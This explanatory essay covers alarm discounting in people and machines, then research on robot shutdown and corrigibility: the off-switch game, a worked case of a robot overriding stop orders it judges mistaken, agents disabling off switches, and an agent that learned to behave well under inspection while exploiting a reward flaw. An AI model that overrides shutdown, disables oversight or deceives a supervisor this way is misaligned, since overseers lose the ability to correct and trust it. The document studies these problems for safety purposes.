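On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a delay that Uber had built into the braking system because of concerns about false alarms.

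Uber's designers worried that the car would brake or swerve violently for hazards that didn't exist, so they made the system wait one second before braking in an emergency while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Emergencies included any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. The operator could take over during the delay, but the system didn't sound an alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked if it could still avoid a collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

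| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman and the system classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The system classifies her as a vehicle, then switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
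| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the system starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes hold of the steering |

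The delay was only part of the problem. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded its record of the woman's movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. By the time it detected an emergency, 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds had passed, and braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. Braking immediately could still have reduced the impact speed, but the delay took up one of the remaining 1.2 seconds.

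The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, among other factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to produce false alarms. But it objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, because the combination left fewer safeguards.

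The designers wrote the delay into the system. The car had not learned from a run of false alarms to hold off braking, so this was not learned discounting. But the designers had to weigh the harm of reacting to nothing against the harm of reacting too late, the same tradeoff that is settled through training for the delivery robot.

The safeguards in Tempe were also less independent than they may have looked. The operator was the main protection during the delay, but people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. The operator had spent five of the last six seconds looking down. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

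### Alarm fatigue in people

People who hear too many unhelpful alarms may stop responding to them properly, which hospital staff call *alarm fatigue*. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and earlier studies found that more than 80% required no action.

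Bonafide and colleagues tested whether alarms that require no action slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and timed their responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. No action was needed for 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward. The more of these alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm.

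In intensive care, 76% of alarms about a patient's condition were accurate, but only 13% required action. Fixing faulty sensors would therefore not remove all the alarms that nurses learn to ignore.

The slower responses don't prove that the nurses were fatigued, because Bonafide and colleagues couldn't adjust for workload or for how ill each patient was. The study also counted earlier alarms from the same patient, so some nurses may have learned, correctly, that this patient's alarms rarely mattered. Later research by Bonafide's group, which Healio reported in *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), linked response times to the severity of the patient's condition, the number of patients per nurse, how long the nurse had been working, and fatigue.

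Some nurses go further and silence an alarm. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse described a colleague who had her back to a patient whose blood pressure suddenly fell. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so the staff noticed late. They resuscitated the patient, who did not recover as well as they had hoped.

Laboratory experiments can control how often alarms are true. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), most of the 138 students responded to about the same share of alarms as were true. They were also doing a demanding task, and every response took attention away from it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that ignoring alerts helped in a similar situation. As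 a cockpit warning system became more prone to false alerts, student pilots complied with it less and did better at their simulated flying task.

The best evidence against the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts teach people to ignore true ones, comes from air traffic control. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts that warned of aircraft coming too close together, 47% of which were false. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts responded more slowly or less often to true ones, and concluded that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent". Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

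That result may not hold where false alerts are much more common. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route control were a nuisance, not far from the 47% that Wickens and colleagues found. But in the West African airspace examined in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false. The study by Wickens and colleagues can't show how controllers would respond to alerts that are almost never true.

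Research on weather warnings is also mixed. Fadurudeen cites a study in which the share of local warnings that were false alarms predicted how people responded to warnings, but not how many false alarms they thought they had received. A survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States suggested that fears of a cry-wolf effect may be exaggerated.

The results probably differ partly because the two groups have different information besides the alarms. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar, so they have often noticed a conflict before the alert sounds. A nurse outside a patient's room may have only the alarm. This fits the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which people who could check alarms against other data ignored far fewer of them. However, the studies differ in many other ways, and none tested this explanation across both professions.

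### From people to trained robots

The basic pattern probably also applies to artificial agents, because it doesn't depend on human psychology. If responding to an alarm rarely improves the outcome, any learner that improves with feedback will tend to respond less. A second source of information should help a robot too, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first.

Unlike a nurse, the delivery robot doesn't get fatigued by alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses reported stress and disturbed sleep related to alarms. For the robot, the thousandth alarm of the day produces the same input as the first. A quieter alarm or a rest might help a nurse respond, but neither would change the robot's value estimates.

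A nurse can also learn that an alarm has become reliable without witnessing an emergency. If a colleague mentions that a technician replaced the faulty monitor that morning, the nurse can start taking its alarms seriously at once. The delivery robot's policy has no input for such news, so unless someone retrains it or changes the software, it can learn about the repair only from what happens after an alarm. An agent built on a language model could read a message about the repair, although it might not act on it.

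People tend to keep responding to some alarms. When a quarter of alarms are true, a person who matches that rate still responds to about one in four, while a greedy robot responds to all of them or none. Nurses also differ, so if one ignores an alarm, another may still come. But if a thousand delivery robots share a frozen policy that ignores the alarm at a staircase, they will all drive on when it sounds.

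## What if the unreliable signal is a human's order to stop?

When a person orders a robot to stop, the order is evidence that the robot's current action would do harm, much like an alarm from the drop sensor. But people sometimes misjudge a situation, press the button by accident, or can't see something the robot can. A robot that weighs orders the way it weighs alarms can learn to discount orders for the same reasons, and someone may then be unable to stop it in an emergency.

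### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The human knows U and the robot doesn't, but the robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for example after disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
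- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either switches it off, for 0, or lets it go ahead, for U.

A rational human presses the switch only if U is negative, so a robot that waits avoids the bad outcomes without losing any good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Because the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive, they compare this result to the theorem that free evidence can't hurt an ideal agent.

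The robot has to be uncertain about U for this to work. If it is sure of U, it can't learn anything from the human's choice, and waiting is best only if the human never makes a mistake. The human's choice also has to depend on U. Lightning can switch a robot off too, but a strike gives no information about whether the robot's action was good, so the robot has no reason to leave itself exposed. For similar reasons, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

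Most people are more reliable than a toddler but less than perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also considered a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake:

probability of letting the robot act = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β))

The larger β is, the more erratic the human. If β is 10, the human wrongly stops 27% of actions worth +10 and wrongly allows 12% of actions worth −20. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting beats the better of the other two options by:

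gain = σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The gain rises with the robot's uncertainty, σ². It falls if the robot's estimate strongly favors or opposes the action, or if the human's choice barely depends on U. But making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. In simulations, this loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

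*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows what the robot should do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### How often can the human be wrong?

Suppose the delivery robot can save time by driving through a meeting room. With probability 0.8, nobody minds and the shortcut is worth +10. With probability 0.2, it ruins an important meeting and is worth −20. A supervisor can stop the robot, but decides wrongly with probability e in either case.

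If the robot drives through without waiting, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits, the supervisor allows a good shortcut with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the average is:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

Waiting is better if 8 − 12e is more than 4, which means that e must be below one third.

The same bound applies if the supervisor has already told the robot to stop. The probability of a mistaken stop order is 0.8e, and the probability of a correct one is 0.2 × (1 − e). A policy of overriding stop orders gains 10 in the first case and loses 20 in the second, so compared with obeying, it changes the average result by:

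0.8e × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − e) × 20 = 12e − 4

This is positive if e is above one third. The two bounds match because waiting gives a different result from acting alone only when the supervisor says stop, so there is no point in waiting if such orders aren't worth obeying.

| Supervisor's error rate | Average result of waiting | Chance that a stop order is correct | Average gain from overriding a stop order |
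|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 69% | −10.8 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 50% | −5.0 |
| 33.3% | 4.0 | 33% | 0 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 27% | +1.8 |

A robot that has learned to estimate the supervisor's error rate at 40% will therefore override the order. The robot has no wish to survive, and its calculation doesn't include what happens to it after the shutdown.

The delivery robot overrides the order because it thinks this particular order is probably a mistake, but many discussions of shutdown are about agents that resist because of what they could achieve later. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, sums up that motive as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a formal version by Elliott Thornley, in which an agent can make it more or less likely that someone presses its shutdown button. Under certain conditions, an agent that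 expects better results if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent the press.

By the definitions used earlier, the delivery robot is discounting the order. If the designers had set the penalty for ruining a meeting at 5 instead of 20, the robot would override any order with less than a two-thirds chance of being correct. That would include some orders it considered probably correct, and overriding those would be deliberate disregard.

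The robot could also misjudge the supervisor's error rate. Suppose 40% of the stop orders it receives are mistaken. The supervisor's error rate is then only about 14%, because good shortcuts are four times as common as bad ones and so provide more opportunities for a mistaken stop. A robot that took the 40% for the error rate would override orders it should obey. As with alarms, a robot that always obeys may never find out which orders were mistaken.

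The bound also gets stricter as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95% sure that nobody minds the shortcut, it should obey only if the supervisor's error rate is below 9.5%. As it learns what people in the building want, it will therefore start overriding supervisors whom it used to obey, even if they are just as accurate as before.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

Overriding a supervisor who is wrong 40% of the time gives people more of what they want, provided the robot is right about the error rate. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this tradeoff more generally. In its model, a human orders an action at each step, and the robot either obeys or does something else. One robot always obeys, while another infers what the human wants from the orders it has received and chooses the action that fits best.

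They proved that the second robot, if it makes ideal inferences, never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. Its advantage comes entirely from disobedience, because the two robots get the same result whenever it follows the order. In simulations, a robot that inferred preferences obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. It eventually gained most with the most erratic humans, although it took longer to learn from their orders.

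These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human. An ideal Bayesian robot may choose different actions if it is wrong about how erratic the human is. A simpler robot, which looks for the preferences that make the human's orders most probable, still ranks the actions in the same order, because this mistake multiplies all of its estimated preferences by the same factor.

Leaving out something the human cares about is more dangerous than including something irrelevant. Suppose the supervisor keeps sending the delivery robot away from a corridor where someone is recording audio, but the robot's model of human preferences doesn't include noise. The robot can't represent the reason for these orders, so it treats them as mistakes. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and some would have done better to obey every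 order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. This helped robots whose models were missing features and did no harm to the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

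### When the robot's goal is wrong

The ten-order check can fail if another part of the robot is faulty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a hypothetical robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. The human always orders the good one. The robot records both as the same action, concludes that it has predicted every order correctly, and from then on always performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the check and then ignores every order to stop.

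His main example is a programming error in the robot's goal. There are two equally likely situations, and continuing is worth +2 in the first and −50 in the second. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot values continuing in the second situation at +54. In that situation the human orders it to stop, but the faulty robot continues because it values continuing above stopping in both situations. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain from the robot when it works.

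The robot in this example assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99% of the time. It still disobeys the order to stop because, according to its faulty goal, stopping is never best, so it can only explain the order as one of the human's rare mistakes. The error-rate calculation therefore gives no protection if the payoffs in it are wrong.

Carey then considers a robot with hard-coded obedience to shutdown orders. The human can ask for a safe action worth 1 and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which gives an average result of 0.9. But the faulty version of the robot will avoid situations in which the shutdown button works, if it can. A large reward for shutting down would make robots without the fault shut down as well. The reward could instead equal whatever the robot would have earned by continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse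 off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot even slightly better off. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from the off switch. If it had another source, it might prefer to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the absence of another source as a condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

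### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human can give bad orders because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that has obtained some code to delete files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case; not running it is worth 0.

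| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average result of 1. The best plan is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75.

An assistant that always asks would get the wrong answer about legacy code every time, because the person refuses when the code would gain 3 and agrees when it would lose 1. The person's answers about modern code are always right. The overall error rate is 50%, but the assistant can predict errors much better from the kind of code than from that average.

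If the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, it can always leave the decision to them. But telling the person only a little more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two new kinds of code, when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. When the person knows the full number, it should ask about only one kind of code. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person gets fewer chances to stop the assistant. Garber and colleagues showed that letting the assistant send short messages can also make it defer less.

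*The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to apply human oversight if people can't check everything. Its approach doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about what people want.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Another approach is to make the robot stop whether or not it trusts the order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. But if the robot keeps learning, it may learn to avoid situations in which people stop it.

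*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot stops every time. But the lost reward gives it an incentive to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Another robot might learn to disable its off button.

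An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't affect what it eventually learns to do. It ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again. During an interruption, a separate policy chooses the agent's actions, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on a small detail of its update rule. Q-learning, the method described earlier, values an action partly by the highest estimate for any action available in the next situation. A similar method called *Sarsa* uses the estimate for the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person forced it.

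Suppose driving through the meeting room is worth 10, stopping outside is worth 0, and the supervisor stops the robot at the door half the time. With a discount factor of 1, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to going to the door, while Sarsa assigns it 5. If a detour is worth 7, the Sarsa robot takes the detour and avoids the supervisor. The Q-learning robot keeps going to the door and earns only 5 on average, because its value estimate doesn't take the interruptions into account.

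Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so the button can't work every time. Under one schedule they proved sufficient, with its constant set to 1, a press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps, though the failure rate approaches zero as training continues. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the idea to several agents learning together.

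A robot can ignore an interruption when learning and still obey it. The Q-learning robot stops whenever the override takes effect, but doesn't count the stop against the route. This holds only if the order directly replaces the robot's action. If the order is just another observation, such as a flashing light, Q-learning treats it like the drop alarm, and the robot will learn to drive on if that earns more reward.

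Safe interruptibility also discards the evidence about human preferences that makes the robot wait in the off-switch game. The supervisor may have stopped the robot because it would disturb the people in the meeting, but the robot will try the same room again tomorrow. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right reward, so the robot has nothing to learn about its goal from an interruption.

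### Which algorithms adapt to a supervisor?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied situations where an agent's policy chooses one action but a different one happens, whether because a supervisor steps in or a motor is faulty. They compared Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa and an *evolution strategy*. *Empirical Sarsa* learns from the action that happened, while *Virtual Sarsa* learns from one drawn from the agent's own policy. The evolution strategy tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward.

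In one test, the agent can do a task either in a simulation or in reality, and can either complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing it properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. But if the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3.

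| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | What it does in the simulation | What it tries to do in reality | Reward in its chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Exploits the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

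Each algorithm's learned policy was the same in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa acted as if there were no supervisor, and the supervisor caught them every time. Empirical Sarsa stayed in the simulation, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the reward's flaw in the real world. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two agents that earned the least may be the best ones to have, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

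Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether all algorithms could easily be made safely interruptible, and mentioned methods that search directly for a good policy as a doubtful case. The evolution strategy, which is one of these methods, learned to deceive the supervisor.

The other two tests were small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but doing so makes many of its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with Empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy disabled the off switch but avoided the whisky.

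An agent that ignores changes to its actions doesn't protect itself from a supervisor, but it doesn't protect itself from drunkenness or damage either. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can get the right behaviour in both worlds by treating the drunken moves as part of the environment and the supervisor's interventions as changes to the agent's actions. This requires them to know in advance which changes the agent should ignore. The proofs apply only to agents that keep a separate estimate for every situation and action, so a neural network trained with Q-learning might not behave the same way.

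### Learning from a critic of unknown accuracy

People can also correct a robot by telling it afterwards whether an action was good or bad. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, presents REPaIR, a method for deciding how much to trust such feedback. The feedback may come from a person or a sensor, and may be accurate in some situations but not in others.

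REPaIR compares the critic's feedback with the total reward for each attempt at a task. For every action in every situation, it records the best total the robot has earned on an attempt that included that action. If the critic called the action good, the trust in that feedback is:

trust = (best total with this action − lowest recorded total) ÷ (highest recorded total − lowest recorded total)

If the critic called the action bad, the trust is 1 minus this fraction. The robot keeps feedback with high trust, discards feedback with middling trust, and reverses feedback with very low trust, treating "bad" as "good".

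Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated robot learning to put four objects in one bin and two in another. They varied the share of situations in which the critic was right from none to all. They added REPaIR to three existing methods and compared each with the same method at about ten fixed levels of trust in the critic. With one method, REPaIR did at least as well as most of the fixed levels however accurate the critic was. With the other two, it did so except when the critic was always right, where it did significantly worse than half of the fixed levels with one method and 60% with the other.

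The best results came from a fixed level of trust that matched the critic's real accuracy, but a designer would have to know that accuracy beforehand. In another test, a real robot learned to grasp a cup using feedback from a camera. Its arm completely blocked the camera's view in a quarter of positions. REPaIR had the highest average score in this test, but with only five runs per method, the differences were not statistically significant.

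Kessler Faulkner and colleagues stress that their method, REPaIR, needs a correct reward function. Suppose the delivery robot's reward counts time but not ruined meetings. Trips through the meeting room then earn the highest total reward, so if the supervisor calls them bad, REPaIR will give that feedback a trust of about 0 and reverse it. The robot will treat each complaint as encouragement to use the room again.

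## Why do observers take discounting for a deliberate choice?

People often talk about a machine's accident as if the machine had intended it. At least twice in the past decade, journalists have reported a robot's fall as a suicide, although nobody had found evidence that the robot chose to fall.

### Two falls reported as suicides

On 17 July 2017, a K5 security robot, about five feet tall and made by Knightscope, ended up face down in a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington, DC. The company had spent just over a week programming it and mapping the site, according to KPBS's *When Robot Face-Plants In Fountain, Onlookers Show Humanity* (2017). *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself* (Keating, 2017) recounts that a man who worked there posted a photograph with the words "We were promised flying cars, instead we got suicidal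 robots". In *Security Robot Takes Its Own Life in DC Fountain Tragedy* (2017), archived by the AI Incident Database, an ExtremeTech writer described a robot that had apparently "lost all patience for its job". Knightscope itself tweeted in the robot's voice about taking a dip in the heat.

The K5 had cliff detectors, which do the same job as the delivery robot's drop sensor. In the week of the accident, a robotics engineer guessed that reflections from the water had confused them (Robitzski, *'Suicidal Robot' Shows AI Still has a Long Way to Go*). Knightscope investigated and blamed loose bricks. A company vice president said that the wheels skidded, that the algorithm meant to detect the skid missed it, and that this made the cliff detection system "not suitable for that instance" (Robitzski's later article, *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'*). He did not explain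 how a missed skid could have that effect, and no outside investigator seems to have checked the account. If this account is right, the K5 most resembles the robot with the loose cable, because its warning system failed when it was needed.

On 20 June 2024, a delivery robot fell about two metres down a staircase at the city council in Gumi, South Korea. It had carried documents there since August 2023, took the lift by itself and had its own civil service card. Witnesses saw it "circling in one spot as if something was there" before the fall, according to Free Malaysia Today's *S. Korean administrative robot defunct after apparent 'suicide'* (2024). An official called it "one of us". The Asia Business Daily's *Silently Working Then Suddenly Rushing Down Stairs* collected online comments such as "Even robots are tired of K-work". Korean headline writers asked why "the diligent civil officer"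 had done it and whether the work had been too hard.

The cause of the Gumi fall is still unknown. The robot's manufacturer, Bear Robotics, collected the pieces for analysis. *South Korea records the world's first 'robot suicide'* (2024) reports that officials suspected a navigation error, a programming bug or a failed sensor, but it appears to date the fall to 27 June, a day after the city announced it. Later that year, Cuthbertson reported no cause in *A robot was found 'dead' at work* and pointed out that someone may have pushed the robot. No finding seems to have appeared since.

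There is no evidence that either robot had learned to discount a sensor. The two cases are evidence only about the people who watched, and they are fairly weak evidence because many of those people were joking. Some people do seem to take such stories seriously. In 2023, a video of a collapsing warehouse robot spread with the claim that the robot had "self-terminated" after 15 minutes of work. Swann (2023), in *Do robots get tired of working, too?*, rated the claim false. A prototype had fallen a few times during a several-day trade show, and its manufacturer said the falls did not mean it had decided to stop working.

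### What makes a machine seem to have a mind

Experiments show that people see intentions in things much simpler than robots. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student described the film in geometrical terms. The rest described living beings, usually people, and many told a story with a bully and a chase.

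Unpredictable behaviour strengthens the impression of a deliberate choice. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to think the computers had minds. People also attributed more of a mind to devices described to them as unpredictable than to those described as predictable. In the last study, thinking of something in human terms made it seem easier to understand and predict. The researchers concluded that people attribute minds to things partly because they want to feel able to predict and control them.

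The Gumi robot fits this pattern, since it spun on the spot and then rushed at the stairs. A robot that has learned to ignore its alarm might fit it too, but only for some observers. A technician who has watched it pass fifty false alarms knows what it will do at the next one, but a visitor without that experience may hear an alarm, see the robot speed past, and assume it has a motive.

*Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) summarises several other studies comparing how people explain the behaviour of robots and humans. Thellman and colleagues showed people a human and a robot doing various things on a screen, and asked them to rate qualities of each behaviour, including how intentional it was. The ratings were similar for both. De Graaf and Malle asked people to explain written examples of behaviour in their own words, and people used similar kinds of explanation for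 robots and humans. Roselli and colleagues found that people whose work depends on understanding minds, such as psychotherapists, attributed intentions to robots more often than roboticists did.

These ratings could be just a manner of speaking, as when someone says that a car refuses to start. Lebrun and colleagues therefore looked at what people did. A human or a robot offered each participant either a cookie or a cookie and $2. In earlier experiments with human offerers, adding the money had lowered acceptance from 39.4% to 20.5% in person and from 55.2% to 34.6% online, apparently because people suspected a catch. Adding the money also lowered acceptance when a robot made the offer, both in person and in an online version with 481 participants, although people were more willing overall to accept an offer from a robot than from a human.

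Lebrun and colleagues favour the explanation that people who see behaviour without a sufficient reason imagine a hidden one. Driving past a sounding alarm towards a staircase also has no obvious reason, and observers can supply one by saying "it wanted to fall". The comparison is imperfect because someone who turns down money offered by a robot may suspect the people who programmed it rather than the robot itself.

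Observers also blame a robot more readily if they think it acts on its own. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes a study in which 164 people read about or saw workplace accidents and tended to blame the robots only if they believed the robots were autonomous. Many people will see a robot that learned its policy by trial and error as autonomous, since nobody wrote the rule it followed.

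None of these experiments tested whether people think a robot that ignores an alarm disbelieves it or doesn't care, which is the most important question for learned discounting. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to do, for example by showing half of the participants the robot's history of false alarms. Without that evidence, the best reason to expect observers to get the answer wrong is a logical argument.

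### One action, two explanations

If a recording shows the delivery robot driving on while its alarm sounds, the robot may have treated the alarm as reliable but given little weight to avoiding a fall (the *indifferent robot*), or it may have given weight to avoiding a fall but treated the alarm as noise (the *doubting robot*).

As before, a robot that chooses well drives on if its estimated probability of a drop, multiplied by its penalty for a fall, is less than 1, the penalty for a stop. The doubting robot estimates a 1.9% probability of a drop and has a fall penalty of 30, so its expected loss from driving on is 0.56. An indifferent robot might estimate a 95% probability but have a fall penalty of only 0.59, which gives the same expected loss. Both robots drive on, and the recording looks the same.

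A careful observer can put this in terms of odds:

odds of indifference after watching = odds of indifference before watching × (chance that an indifferent robot drives on ÷ chance that a doubting robot drives on)

The behaviour is certain under both indifference and doubt, so seeing it does not change the odds between them. An observer who thought indifference four times as likely as doubt before watching the recording should still think so after watching it, or after watching a thousand more recordings of the same behaviour.

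Varying the cost of a stop would not distinguish the two robots either, because both would begin to stop once the cost fell below 0.56. Their choices at this alarm depend only on the probability multiplied by the penalty. An observer can infer that product from their behavior, but has to assume something about one factor to work out the other. The next section covers tests that separate the two factors.

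The table shows what an observer must conclude from seeing the robot drive on, given an assumption about what it believed.

| Probability of a drop that the observer thinks the robot assigned | What driving on then implies about its penalty for a fall |
|---|---|
| 100% | Less than 1, the cost of a stop |
| 50% | Less than 2 |
| 10% | Less than 10 |
| 1.9% | Less than about 54 |

The robot's actual penalty for falling is 30. An observer who assumes that the robot trusted the alarm completely will conclude that it minded falling less than a short delay, and may easily go on to say that it chose to fall. The first conclusion follows from the assumption, but it is wrong because the robot did not trust the alarm completely.

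Falling lowers even the indifferent robot's reward, but by too little to make stopping worthwhile. The robot would aim to fall only if the penalty were negative, so that falling earned a reward. Driving on is consistent with a negative penalty, which is also less than 1, but doesn't particularly support that explanation.

### Why the false premise is tempting

Someone watching a recording of an accident can hear the alarm, can usually see the staircase clearly, and knows the outcome. It is natural for them to assume that the robot knew all this too.

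People mostly post videos of the falls, which makes this worse. Over 100,000 approaches, a robot that always drives on will fall 100 times, 95 of them with the alarm sounding, and will drive safely through 4,995 false alarms. Someone who watched only the falls would hear 95 true alarms and no false ones, and would reasonably wonder how any machine could ignore such a good sensor. But the robot learned from all 5,090 alarms, of which 1.9% were true.

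An engineer who reviews only accident reports has the same problem, even with full access to the footage. The engineer can address it by also reviewing alarms that weren't followed by an accident. These show what evidence the robot had about the alarm's reliability, though they can't prove what it learned from that evidence.

### Working backwards to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed a mathematical account of how people infer goals. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer runs the process in reverse, asking which goals would have made the observed path a sensible one:

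probability of a goal, given the path ∝ probability of the path, given the goal × probability of the goal beforehand

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The researchers tested the idea with animations of a figure moving around a simple maze, and it was good at predicting where people thought the figure was heading.

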